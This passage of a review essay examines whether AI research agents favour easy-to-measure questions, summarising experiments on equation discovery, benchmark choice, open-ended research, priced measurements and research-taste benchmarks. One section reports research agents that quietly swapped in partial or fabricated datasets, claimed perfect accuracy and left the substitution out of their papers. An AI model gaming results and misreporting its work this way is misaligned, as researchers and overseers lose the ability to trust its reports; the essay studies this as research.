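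Each trial had 12 rounds. In each round, the agent saw all the data so far and the equations that fitted them best, proposed up to three new equations and chose two conditions to measure. Cang ran 32 pairs of trials with the peak in different places, and both agents in a pair got the same starting data. The instructions gave only the input ranges, the noise level and the goal, so the agents decided for themselves how to pick conditions.

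Two sensible rules together steered the agents away from the peak. The software ranked equations by the Bayesian information criterion, which adds up an equation's squared errors, in units of the noise, and then adds a penalty for each adjustable parameter equal to the natural logarithm of the number of measurements. Lower scores are better. A peak needs three extra parameters, for its height, position and width. After six rounds an agent has 32 measurements, so including a peak adds 3 × ln 32, or about 10 points, to the penalty. If no measurement lies inside the band, the peak does not reduce the squared errors, and the equation falls in the ranking. The leading equations are therefore all smooth curves.

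The other rule is to measure where the leading equations' predictions differ most, since the result should rule some of them out. Smooth curves fitted to the same data agree closely in the middle of the range, where they are nearly flat, and differ mostly near zero, where they are steepest. The rule therefore places the next measurement near zero. That measurement refines the curves slightly, but they still agree across the gap that contains the peak, so the rule doesn't place the following measurement in the gap either. Before Sonnet 5.5 first measured inside the band, its top three equations differed most in the lowest tenth of the range in 78% of rounds, and inside the band in 0.8%.

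GPT-6.1-Sol usually measured closer to where the equations differ most. On a scale where 1 means measuring exactly there, its median was 0.92, compared with 0.48 for Sonnet 5.5. It used its rounds to try to separate curves that typically differed by less than the noise in a single measurement.

| Method of choosing conditions | Trials with a measurement inside the band | Trials solved |
|---|---|---|
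| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 59% | 22% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 3% | 0% |
| Random sampling | 82% | Fits no equations |
| Interval bisection | 100% | Fits no equations |

Interval bisection repeatedly measures the midpoint of the widest unmeasured interval. Its perfect record somewhat overstates its performance, because Cang applied it only to the input that carried the peak. Random sampling doesn't require knowing which input that is, and it still reached the band more often than either agent.

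In one trial, Sonnet 5.5 measured near the edge of the band in round 5, where the peak raised the output by only 1.6 standard deviations of the noise. Two readings of that size add about 5 points to the smooth curve's errors, less than the 10-point penalty for including a peak, so the smooth curve still scored better. In round 9, it measured a point where the peak raised the output by 15.7 standard deviations, which added nearly 500 points to the smooth curve's errors. Sonnet 5.5 proposed a peak in the next round, measured across the band and recovered the equation.

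To study this stage further, Cang ran Sonnet 5.5 on 32 more trials. Across all 64 trials, it measured inside the band in 32, and it solved 11 of those and none of the others. It solved all ten trials in which it measured at least three positions inside the band, one of five with two positions, and none of 17 with only one. An agent that already suspects a peak will measure more positions, so the number of positions is partly a sign of success rather than its cause. Sonnet 5.5 also did better when it got a strong reading early, solving nine of 11 trials when the first one came by round 9 and none of eight when it came later.

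Both agents also limited their search by choosing whole-number values of the second input about four-fifths of the time. Sonnet 5.5 reached 19 of the 23 bands that contained a whole number, but none of the nine that lay between whole numbers.

All measurements were equally easy to make, so a preference for easier ones does not explain why the agents missed the peak. Their poor search resembled the streetlight effect because the data they already had determined where they looked next. The test system was artificial, and the agents could not run code, which might have helped them plan. But any closed-loop system that scores experiments by how much its models disagree has the same weakness when all the models leave out the same thing.

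Agents can also search badly by repeating themselves. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five language models a fixed number of noisy measurements to find the best of many candidates. Three models used most of their measurements to repeat tests of candidates they had already tried. They did this less when given a list of untried candidates, so the cause was a shortage of new candidates worth trying rather than caution.

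### Choosing easy benchmarks

An earlier experiment varied how easy it was to succeed. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) studied Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist-v2, two systems that run machine-learning experiments and write papers about them. Each system had to invent an algorithm that classifies sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, and choose four of 20 datasets to test it on. The datasets ranged from very easy to very hard, but Luo and colleagues gave them meaningless names, shuffled their order and made them all the same size. In one version of the instructions, each dataset came with a reference score that stood for the best result so far and was higher for easier datasets. The other version had no reference scores. Each system ran 1,000 times with each version.

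The reference scores changed the choices of AI Scientist-v2 considerably.

| Share of choices by difficulty of the dataset | Easiest | Second easiest | Middle | Second hardest | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reference scores | 18.0% | 17.9% | 22.6% | 18.2% | 23.3% |
| With reference scores | 47.1% | 16.4% | 11.5% | 9.0% | 15.9% |

The table covers only the roughly one-third of runs in which AI Scientist-v2 stated which datasets it would use. Agent Laboratory showed no preference for any level of difficulty. In 82.4% of the runs where it made a choice, it took the first four datasets on the list, and it did so almost as often without the reference scores. Any study of this kind therefore needs to randomize the order of the list. Otherwise, when easy datasets come first, an agent that picks from the top will appear to prefer easy ones.

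AI Scientist-v2 seems to have preferred easy success, but its instructions complicate this reading. It was asked to choose datasets that suited the algorithm's strengths, which invites a favourable choice. It was also asked to improve on the reference scores, and the easiest datasets left the least room for improvement, so a system trying to beat those scores should have avoided them. It may simply have favoured high scores without working out where it could do well. The datasets were equally large, so differences in computing requirements can't explain the pattern.

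A side finding from a separate test by Luo and colleagues is closer to a preference for easy measurement. They supplied one large dataset and corrupted enough of its labels that no sound method should have scored much above 80%, or 70% in some runs. In two of 20 runs by Agent Laboratory and five of 20 by AI Scientist-v2, the system used only part of the data or made up a dataset. Three of those runs reported perfect accuracy, and some of the resulting papers did not mention the substitution. In one case, the logged reason was faster training or prototyping. Luo and colleagues suggest that the systems' internal feedback rewards quick routes to a high score, but they did not test whether the systems would still have made these substitutions if the supplied dataset had been smaller or faster to use.

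Both systems ran on models from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the benchmark test on newer ones. The figures show how early systems behaved, and current agents could do better or worse.

### Drifting towards a clear metric

In the experiments described so far, agents had to find an equation or raise a score. Du and Chung (2026) studied open-ended tasks in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* They gave agents the main question from each of three recent machine-learning papers, along with the necessary models and software, but withheld the findings. The first question was whether an AI system that plays a box-pushing puzzle makes plans internally. The second was about regularities in the outputs of language models, and the third was about how recurrent neural networks, which process their input one step at a time, keep track of when something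 happened. Before the runs, Du and Chung divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 parts. Afterward, they counted how many parts the agents recovered, with supporting evidence, in their final reports.

The agents worked in Station, a simulated research community where six agents choose their own directions, run experiments and publish papers for one another. Du and Chung expected that without a score, agents would turn to easier questions and justify them as important, so they added a supervisor agent that holds the others to their chosen direction for at least 60 of a run's 300 steps. They also made each agent stop every 50 steps and review its own work as an outside expert would.

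| Source of the question | Findings recovered in Station | Findings recovered by other systems |
|---|---|---|
| Planning in a puzzle-playing system | 75.8% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Regularities in language-model outputs | 70.4% | 32.4–37.0% |
| Time in recurrent networks | 41.9% | 0–11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | 14.4–20.6% |

The other systems were OpenAI's Codex Multiagent-v2, which averaged 15.4%, and AI Scientist-v2 running on three different 2026 models. All had at least as much time for experiments as Station. On the language-model task, they recovered most of the basic findings, which establish that the regularities exist, but almost none of the findings about what the regularities make possible.

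Station did worst on recurrent networks, the task that offered an obvious number to improve. The original paper explains how the networks represent information and forget it. The agents often worked instead on improving the networks' memory performance under limited capacity, where every experiment gives a clear result. They recovered about half of the findings on the limits of memory capacity, but only 7.4% of those on how some networks forget abruptly. The figure for abrupt forgetting had been 25.9% after 100 steps. It may have fallen because the final reports left out earlier work, or by chance, since there were only three runs and they varied widely.

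This drift is the most direct sign in these experiments that agents favour measurable questions. The agents could choose between a question with a clear metric and one without, and nobody told them to maximise memory performance. Clear feedback, rather than a low price, seems to have attracted them. However, the evidence is Du and Chung's interpretation of the research records. Explaining abrupt forgetting may also be harder than improving memory, in which case the agents might have failed at it however much they tried. Giving some agents the same question without the performance metric would help show whether the metric or the difficulty of the question caused the drift. Du and Chung also consider the work on memory performance scientifically valuable.

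Du and Chung tested their additions by removing both the supervisor and the periodic reviews and running the planning task three more times. Recovery fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. The drop was especially large for experiments that alter the puzzle player's internal plans to see whether its moves change, which an agent can do only after it has located the plans. The average project also shortened from 67.0 steps to 55.5. Agents that stay with a direction therefore seem more likely to reach findings that depend on earlier ones. The comparison covers one task and can't separate the effect of the supervisor from that of the reviews. The two additions also explain only part of Station's lead, because without them the agents still recovered three times as many findings as the best of the other systems. The rest may come from the mix of models, the shared papers or another difference between the systems.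 Some models may also have seen the source papers in training, although recalling a finding was not enough to get credit for it.

Recovering a paper's findings doesn't show whether an agent's other ideas are good. Du and Chung asked an author of the planning paper to rate 24 of the agents' proposals that did not overlap with its findings. The author gave 75% of them 1 or 2 points out of 5 and commented that they focused on minor details that would reveal little about the main question. For example, one agent analysed how the puzzle player stores the positions of walls, which never move, until a periodic review prompted it to study the boxes.

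The ratings are weak evidence. They all come from Chung, who co-wrote the paper and may favour its approach. Nobody rated proposals by human researchers for comparison. Even if the ratings are fair, they show that the agents judged importance badly, not that they chose details because they were easy to measure. On two further tasks without a source paper, some of the agents' findings closely matched those in papers released after the models' training data ended, so agents that choose their own direction don't always settle on trivial questions.

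### Dropping ambitious ideas after small tests

An agent can also start with an important question and abandon it too soon. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality down into traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build a detector that raises an alarm when changes in the incoming data make a certain kind of prediction model less accurate. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

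The reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas, but the tests were weak. Each agent first tested its most ambitious hypothesis on a small dataset that it had picked by hand or generated, and dropped the hypothesis when the result was poor. Both gave up their most ambitious targets within ten hours. The detector agent rejected six approaches in 14 hours and then, with 110 hours left before the original deadline, settled on a paper about why such detectors don't work. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded them.

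A negative result from a small test is weak evidence against an idea. Suppose an idea has a 30% chance of being right, and a small test detects a real effect 30% of the time and gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is no effect. A negative result lowers the idea's chance of being right only to 24%. An agent that treats such results as refutations will discard many good ideas and end up with whatever claim a small experiment can support. Relying on easy measurements can therefore lead an agent to neglect important questions even when it prioritizes them.

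Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, so a shortage of money did not force them to run small tests. The personality agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five hours. Avoiding larger tests with money to spare fits measurability bias, but it also fits the explanation Kirgis and colleagues prefer, that the agents misjudged how much they could do in the time and what counts as adequate evidence.

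A second run of the detector task favours their explanation. The agent, now running on GPT-5.6 Sol, used up its $3,000 in just over two days. It spent most of that time moving from one hypothesis to another, and its experiments were again too small. A preference for saving money is unlikely to be the main cause, since an agent that underspent and one that overspent made the same mistake. The first agents also didn't always avoid expensive tests. The personality agent ended its project with a nine-hour experiment on three high-end processors, which failed.

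These are case studies of two questions, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. The agents also had to hand in a paper, so they could not just report no progress. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They also say that their co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or judgement, or had become fixed on an early belief. The group could not settle this from the logs, because the study varied neither the resources a larger test required nor the reward for running one.

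### Putting a price on measurements

In most of these experiments, measurement cost was either constant or whatever the task happened to involve. *SLDBench v2* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing how agents respond to that cost. Its agents look for scaling laws, formulas that predict a large AI model's performance from its size and amount of training data. An agent receives a catalogue of past training runs that lists each run's cost but not its result. It buys results in batches, fits a formula and decides when to stop. Its score depends on how well the formula predicts the results of larger runs, which it can't buy. A score of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than always predicting the average result. In the median task, the most expensive run costs about 9,500 times as much as the cheapest.

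Eight agents worked on 30 tasks. When they received all the results for free, their median scores were between 0.72 and 0.75. When they had to buy results, the medians fell to between 0.24 and 0.57. In the 67 runs where an agent bought all the results, it did about as well as when they were free, so the drop in scores came from what agents chose to buy, not from having to request it.

The agents favoured cheap runs, which often can't distinguish between formulas that give similar predictions for small models but different ones for large models. In one task, the catalogue held 22 series of training runs. An agent could get two cheap results from each series and still not establish how quickly performance improves in any of them. But spending more did not guarantee a better formula, as the results of four of the eight agents show.

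| Model running the agent | Median share of the catalogue's total cost spent | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.0% | 0.57 |
| Hy4-Preview | 3.4% | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.2% | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.6% | 0.24 |

Claude Opus 5.5 got the best score of the eight agents while using very little of its budget. Hy4-Preview used almost the same share and scored much lower, so performance depends on which low-budget runs an agent chooses and whether it adds a high-budget one where it is most useful.

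Meng and colleagues did not subtract spending from the score or limit it, so an agent trying only to maximise its score had no reason to forgo useful results. By that standard, any saving that made the formula worse was a mistake. But the researchers also told agents that spending would be reported alongside accuracy, without specifying how much accuracy a given saving was worth. An agent that took this to mean that spending mattered could reasonably hold back. The expensive runs were also often the only ones that could separate rival formulas, so an agent that avoided them may have been trying to save money or may not have realised what it would learn. Since every purchase serves the same question, the experiment tests how agents choose measurements, not how they choose questions.

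### An experiment that would isolate the cause

To test whether agents avoid expensive measurements more than they should, experimenters would have to change only the price of answering a question. One way is to have an agent choose repeatedly among four questions. Its score is the total worth of its results minus what it spends, so it knows exactly how to weigh spending against results. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) describes a general framework of this kind for language-model agents, in which exploratory actions have costs that reduce the final reward. The numbers below are invented.

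| Question | Price | Chance of success | Worth if it succeeds | Worth if it fails | Average gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, likely to succeed | 2 | 80% | 15 | 0 | 10 |
| Cheap, unlikely to succeed | 2 | 20% | 60 | 0 | 10 |
| Costly, likely to succeed | 20 | 80% | 33 | 18 | 10 |
| Costly, unlikely to succeed | 20 | 20% | 78 | 18 | 10 |

A failed attempt at a costly question still has some value here, as a careful negative result often does. After costs, each costly question has the same possible outcomes as its cheap counterpart. Questions likely to succeed gain 13 or lose 2, and those unlikely to succeed gain 58 or lose 2. An unbiased agent with enough money for any of the questions has no reason to pick cheap ones more than half the time, and neither value nor risk can explain it if the agent consistently does so. A preference for the two questions likely to succeed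 would instead indicate a liking for easy success or an aversion to risk.

Experimenters could also measure how strong the bias is by raising the value of the costly questions until the agent chooses them half the time. If that takes 5 extra units, the agent is giving up as much as half of the average gain to avoid the higher price. Experimenters would have to randomize the order of the questions, because Agent Laboratory often took whichever came first.

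A capable agent might pass this test by simple arithmetic and still neglect costly questions in real research, where nobody states what an answer is worth. A second stage therefore needs a realistic setting in which the experimenters know the truth and the agent doesn't. *DrugTargetWorld* (Margolis, Schmiedmayer and colleagues, 2026) describes one that would suit this purpose. It uses artificial medical databases, each with 54,000 simulated people and a hidden set of proteins that drive a heart disease. Agents search for these proteins and can buy virtual laboratory experiments under three budgets. The proteins have no real names, so the published literature doesn't help. The databases also include a tempting target that improves heart scans but shortens patients' lives, so an agent that trusted the convenient measurement could recommend a harmful treatment. Across 540 runs, none of the nine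 agents reliably distinguished the real causes from proteins that only appeared causal.

Experimenters could adapt such a world by assigning prices at random, making scans cheap and survival data expensive in half of the databases and the reverse in the other half. An agent that responds to cost should shift its purchases when the prices are swapped. One that keeps buying scans even when they are expensive probably has a habit from its training that lower prices for survival data would do little to change. In another set of runs, the agent would have enough money to buy everything and would gain nothing by saving. If it still skipped informative survival data, cost could not justify the choice.

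The experiment also needs a control for bad search, because an agent may neglect a measurement simply because it didn't think of it. In some runs the agent would have to come up with possible measurements itself, and in others it would get a complete list, much as Karim and Keon listed untried candidates. If the list removes the neglect, bad search was the cause. Before each purchase, the agent would also predict how much each option would improve its final answer. If it expects survival data to help most and can afford them but buys scans anyway, it is showing a preference. If it wrongly expects the scans to help more, it has misjudged their value, and changing its incentives won't help until it gets better at judging evidence.

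Cang's two agents behaved very differently under identical instructions, so the experiment would need several models and many runs of each. It would also need a comparison with the best plan for each database, which the experimenters can approximate because they know the hidden causes. The experiment's main weakness is that spending simulated money has no real consequences for the agent. An agent that spends freely in a simulation may be more careful when it shares a real instrument with other projects, or when its operator has complained about the last bill.

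## Comparisons of AI and human judgements about what is worth studying

Researchers can also look for measurability bias by asking AI models which research is worth doing and comparing the answers with human judgement. *TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) divides research taste into strategic taste (choosing a problem) and tactical taste (choosing how to work on it). Measurability bias is a fault of strategic taste. Most such studies so far test something closer to tactical taste, and none was designed to detect the bias, so the evidence on it is limited and indirect.

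### Four imperfect yardsticks

*TastyBench* measured research taste by citation velocity, the rate at which a paper collects citations. Leading models were bad at predicting it from summaries of papers, but Mahajan and colleagues suspected that the proxy was flawed. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, point out that citations reflect the visibility of a laboratory and the prestige of a journal or conference more than the quality of the research. Citations also take years to accumulate, and by then a model may have seen the papers in training.

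A paper's suggestions for future work are available as soon as it is published. But they take little effort to write, so authors can list a hard question they don't intend to tackle. They can also leave out the one they are already working on. Later publications are better evidence of what people were willing to spend time on, although they omit failed projects and reflect any preference people have for measurable questions.

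A different problem with expert ratings is that experts often disagree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals, and the researchers' initial preferences agreed only 53% of the time, barely above chance. A single expert may also favour a familiar approach, as the author who rated the Station agents' proposals may have done. And a rating covers only what the rater was asked about. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) labels 1,099 machine-learning proposals with the soundness scores that conference reviewers gave the original papers, but a sound plan can address a trivial question. None of these measures resolves Khosrowi's doubt that anyone can specify importance in advance.

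### Choosing the next direction

Trehan and Chopra wrote 80 questions using authors' suggestions for future work in 19 machine-learning papers. The papers appeared between December 2025 and February 2026, after the models' stated training cutoffs. Each question described a paper's goal and results and asked which of two directions the project should pursue next. One direction came from the paper's authors and the other from a similar paper. In one question, the project had trained agents to search biomedical papers. Its authors suggested giving the agents tools that scientists use, such as one for following citations. The alternative was to let experts approve or redirect the agents' decisions.

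The order of the options can influence a model's choice, so eight models answered every question twice, once in each order. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Chose the authors' direction both times | Chose the alternative both times | Changed with the order | Chose the authors' direction, average of both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.5% | 15.0% | 17.5% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 57.5% | 30.0% | 12.5% | 64% |
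| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% | 26.2% | 18.8% | 64% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.0% | 35.0% | 20.0% | 55% |
| Random choice | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 50% |

In a pilot with ten people, who saw each question in only one order, participants chose the authors' direction 61% of the time. The last column suggests the models were about as close to the authors as these people were. The comparison is rough, because the participants answered only 23 of the questions and had a median of three years' experience in machine learning. Trehan and Chopra avoid comparing the two groups directly.

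A model could agree with the authors without having good judgement. In 64 of the 80 questions, the authors' suggestion resembled the description of the project more closely than the alternative did, so a program that always picked the more similar text would have agreed with the authors more often than any of the models did.

The disagreements are more informative. In 169 cases, a model chose the alternative both times. Trehan and Chopra classified each of the two directions in these cases as one of five types, and in 128 cases the types differed. The table shows how often models turned down each type and how often they picked it instead.

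| Type of direction | Turned down | Picked instead |
|---|---|---|
| Change the method or system | 51 | 35 |
| Build datasets, benchmarks or tools | 49 | 29 |
| Apply the method to a practical use | 17 | 1 |
| Test the method at other scales or in other settings | 9 | 47 |
| Explain why a result holds | 2 | 16 |

None of the types corresponds to ease of measurement, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Testing a known method in new settings can often reuse an existing metric, while the benefits of a practical application are often harder to score. The models' shift from applications to such tests therefore fits a preference for measurable work, but they also moved towards explanations, which are hard to score too. In one case, GPT-5.2 Pro dismissed a suggestion to build a new method into existing software as engineering, and said that whether the method generalises was a more important question.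 It did not cite ease as a reason. The counts also depend on which alternatives the questions offered, and several models often disagreed with the authors on the same question.

One project in the question set shows a pull towards feasible ideas more clearly. Its system proposes research ideas, runs them and learns from rewards based on the results. Training raised the average reward but not the highest, and the ideas became simpler and less varied. Ideas that came with longer reasoning were less likely to run successfully. Rewarding ideas that work can therefore favour ideas that are easy to carry out, even if nobody intends this.

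### Proposing and ranking small experiments

In rTaste, agents had to come up with questions themselves. Kanke gave six models seven recent papers on language processing and asked for five small experiments inspired by each paper. Each model did this once as a single agent and once as a team. For every experiment, the agent stated in advance one statistic and the threshold it should pass. It then estimated the probability of passing and ranked the five experiments by how much they were worth pursuing. A separate agent attempted every experiment, and three models judged the results.

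The study's format excluded most questions that are hard to measure, because each experiment had to produce a single number in at most 45 minutes on one graphics processor, without human annotators. The study can therefore show which measurable questions agents prefer, but not whether they would ever choose a hard-to-measure question over a measurable one.

Of the 415 proposed experiments, the judges considered 194 sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the paper in a non-obvious way. About two-thirds of all completed experiments built on the paper, a quarter checked one of its claims and 5% opened a new direction.

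The agents tended to write obvious experiments first. The first experiment an agent wrote was on a list of obvious follow-ups 61% of the time, compared with 35% for the fifth. The agents then ranked their experiments largely in the order they had written them. Their top choices passed the stated threshold 47% of the time, compared with 29% for their bottom choices.

This may reflect a preference for likely success, which AI Scientist-v2 also seemed to show when it chose easy benchmarks. It may also reflect good judgement, because a test is most informative when its result is hardest to predict, which is at about even odds, and 47% is closer to even odds than 29%. The averages aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, because a 47% pass rate could come from a mixture of near-certain passes and near-certain failures.

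GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two-thirds of the experiments that went beyond the paper in a non-obvious way. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 made more conventional proposals, but their experiments took more than twice as much processor time to implement, so computing requirements do not explain which models stayed close to the paper.

The models that judged the experiments ranked obvious follow-ups higher. Among sound experiments, they also favoured those that had passed their thresholds, mostly because these gave clearer evidence. But Kanke found that half of the sound experiments that missed their thresholds were still informative, usually as evidence against the hypothesis. Developers who trained agents on such ratings could end up rewarding questions likely to get a clear positive answer.

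An agent's top choice matched the judges' favourite in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick, but always choosing the experiment written first did about as well. No human researchers did the same task, so the study doesn't show whether people would choose better.

### Matching what a field went on to publish

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI proposals with papers that whole research communities published between January and August 2026. Agents running on six models searched the literature of four areas of computer science, frozen at the end of 2025, and wrote more than 90,000 proposals.

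One measure was how much the proposals and the papers cited the same literature. The other compared their ideas. For each human paper, a language model checked whether any of the most similar proposals had the same type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach or research plan. Matches that are rare among human papers counted for more. Human papers differ from one another, so Zhong and colleagues used how closely the 2026 papers matched each other as the human level. The proposals reached about 26% of that level for citations and 18% for ideas. Writing up to 17 times as many proposals did not close the gap.

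Agents' proposals matched human papers on problems and motivations far more often than on approaches and plans. Zhong and colleagues conclude that agents can find the directions a research community works on but have trouble turning them into the same concrete approaches. That would make choosing what to study a smaller problem for agents than deciding how to study it. But the conclusion applies mainly to agents that were given a topic. For the area of automated research, they counted the tasks that one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, covered when it wrote as many proposals as there were human papers.

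| Who chose the topics | Different tasks covered |
|---|---|
| Human researchers | 200 |
| Agents, with an assigned topic and access to earlier proposals | 192 |
| Agents, with an assigned topic | 125 |
| Agents, with a map of the field but no assigned topic | 39 |
| Agents, with neither | 36 |

Agents that chose for themselves covered less than a fifth as many tasks as people did, and telling them which areas were crowded made almost no difference. This is strong evidence that the agents chose narrowly, though it comes from one model in one field. It does not show that the tasks they missed were hard to measure, because Zhong and colleagues ordered tasks by how common they were. If experts rated all 200 tasks for ease of measurement, the same data could show whether the agents skipped those that were harder to measure.

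A review of 192 proposals and papers gives some evidence against the idea that research agents prefer feasible work. Eleven reviewers, who were not told which documents were AI-written, gave the AI proposals an average of 64 out of 100 for feasibility and 50 for expected success. The human papers got 75 and 71. The gap for presentation was only four points. If agents chose questions mainly because they were feasible, their proposals should have scored higher on feasibility. But the human papers came only from finished projects, which excludes human plans that proved infeasible. The agents may also have aimed for feasible projects and misjudged them. And the reviewers labelled AI proposals as AI-written 86% of the time, so their opinion of AI may have affected the scores.

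The ratings also cast doubt on using later papers to judge AI proposals. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest model in the study, matched the most human ideas and received the lowest ratings. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few, yet reviewers scored its proposals above the human papers for contribution.

### Similar hypotheses from different models

Bisht and colleagues tested 12 models from four companies in the experiment mentioned earlier, which found that models from different companies propose similar hypotheses. Each model read 50 papers on AI for materials discovery and 52 biology papers, and proposed new hypotheses to extend each paper, answering ten times per paper. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated how similar the answers were, with 1 as the maximum. They also estimated how many distinct hypotheses a set of ten answers effectively contained,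 from 1 if all ten were the same to 10 if they had nothing in common.

| Papers | Similarity within one model | Similarity across companies | Distinct hypotheses in ten from one model | Distinct hypotheses in ten from ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | 0.72 | 0.64 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Biology | 0.76 | 0.69 | 2.6 | 3.1 |

Consulting ten models therefore adds less than one distinct hypothesis to what one model produces in ten attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of raising a neglected question. Ten independent attempts would raise it 89% of the time. The chance would be 55% if ten models are equivalent to only 3.6 independent attempts, and 48% if ten attempts by one model are equivalent to 2.9. These figures are rough because the number of distinct hypotheses is not strictly a number of independent attempts.

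Some similarity was unavoidable because all the hypotheses had to extend the same paper. Bisht and colleagues did not collect hypotheses from human scientists, so it is unclear whether ten people would have produced more variety. They suspect that training on human preferences pushes models towards consensus. The results fit that explanation, but the experiment did not vary the training. It also did not record how easy the hypotheses were to test, only how similar they were to one another. Still, it shows that if one model is biased towards questions that are easy to measure, adding other models may not correct the bias.

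The same convergence appeared in rTaste. One of its papers described a faster way to generate text and argued that the method was correct. All eight agents and teams that ran on the four larger models wrote down the same check of that argument as their first experiment.

### AI safety research with and without a score

Some problems in AI safety have good benchmarks and others have none, so we can use the field to roughly compare how AI does with and without a score.

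*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) studied ten alignment failures that have benchmarks, including deception, flattery and the leaking of private information. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, used it to train a small language model for about 30 minutes, and received a score on three to five benchmarks. The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on larger models and improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

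Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting from a human idea did not improve the agents' results.

The agents had a large advantage because they could revise their methods after seeing scores and the researchers could not. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it probably benefited from luck. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. They suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks while agents search for methods.

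They also say that they picked these failures because existing benchmarks could measure success, whereas problems such as supervising systems more capable than their supervisors are hard to score. The choice was sensible for a first test, but it means that people assigned the agents to the measurable part of the field, and the agents' own preferences played no part.

TASTE tests judgement where no such score exists. Ten safety researchers scored AI-written research proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher clearly preferred one, and asked models to pick the preferred one. Scores from other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time. The other models, including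 the Claude Opus 4.8 that had powered the successful agents, scored as low as 41%, and none could be distinguished from guessing. Reversing the order of the two proposals also shifted models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points.

The human figure depends on how it is calculated. For the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. The models' scores are also uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers in *TASTE* had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that Fable 5 reasoned briefly and could not search the web. More reasoning does seem to help Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest.

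Each proposal responded to a question, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. Baig and colleagues found that models made some of their errors because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, although they had been instructed not to focus on this. When the two proposals in a pair responded to different questions, Fable 5 was right 69% of the time.

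None of this shows that the models undervalued proposals that were hard to measure. The proposals were all for empirical projects, modelled on work that one or two people could do in four months, so the benchmark contains little of the slow or unscorable research that measurability bias would affect. The researchers' discussions are more informative. Baig and colleagues found that 21% of disagreements arose because researchers weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, so even experts in one field don't agree on how much a proposal should gain from being easy to carry out.

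The two safety studies fit Christiano's prediction that AI will help most with goals that people can easily measure. But the studies differ in their tasks as well as in whether the AI had a score. The agents developed methods over two days, while the models in TASTE quickly judged other people's choices. An agent with a score also needs much less judgement about what to try. Suppose one method in 50 is good and an agent picks methods at random. With 150 scored attempts, it has a 95% chance of finding a good one. If each attempt takes months and the agent can make only five, the chance is 10%. Success on measurable problems is therefore weak evidence of judgement, but it gives research managers a good reason to assign agents to those problems.

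Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on TASTE, although both were then among the best models on general agent benchmarks. This somewhat supports Christiano's assumption that skill learned on scored tasks transfers poorly to unscored ones, but 92 pairs are too few to rank the models.

Agents can also fail to use the evidence they have. In a study of more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific fields, cited by Bisht and colleagues, agents ignored evidence in 68% of the recorded runs and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26% of cases. The agents worked on given tasks, so the study can't show which questions they would have picked. But an agent that ignores contrary evidence is less likely to notice that it has spent its time on a poor question, especially when there is no score to show this.

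## Publication records of science done with AI

Scientists have used machine learning for decades, so publication records can show which topics they applied it to. These records cover far more research than experiments on agents do, but people chose nearly all the topics. The records are therefore mainly evidence about whether people pick questions that suit their tools, and only indirect evidence about what an automated research agent would choose.

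### A comparison of 41 million papers

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examines how varied AI-assisted research is and why scientists use AI more on some topics than others. Its final version, which *Nature* published in January 2026, covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It leaves out computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop AI methods as well as apply them.

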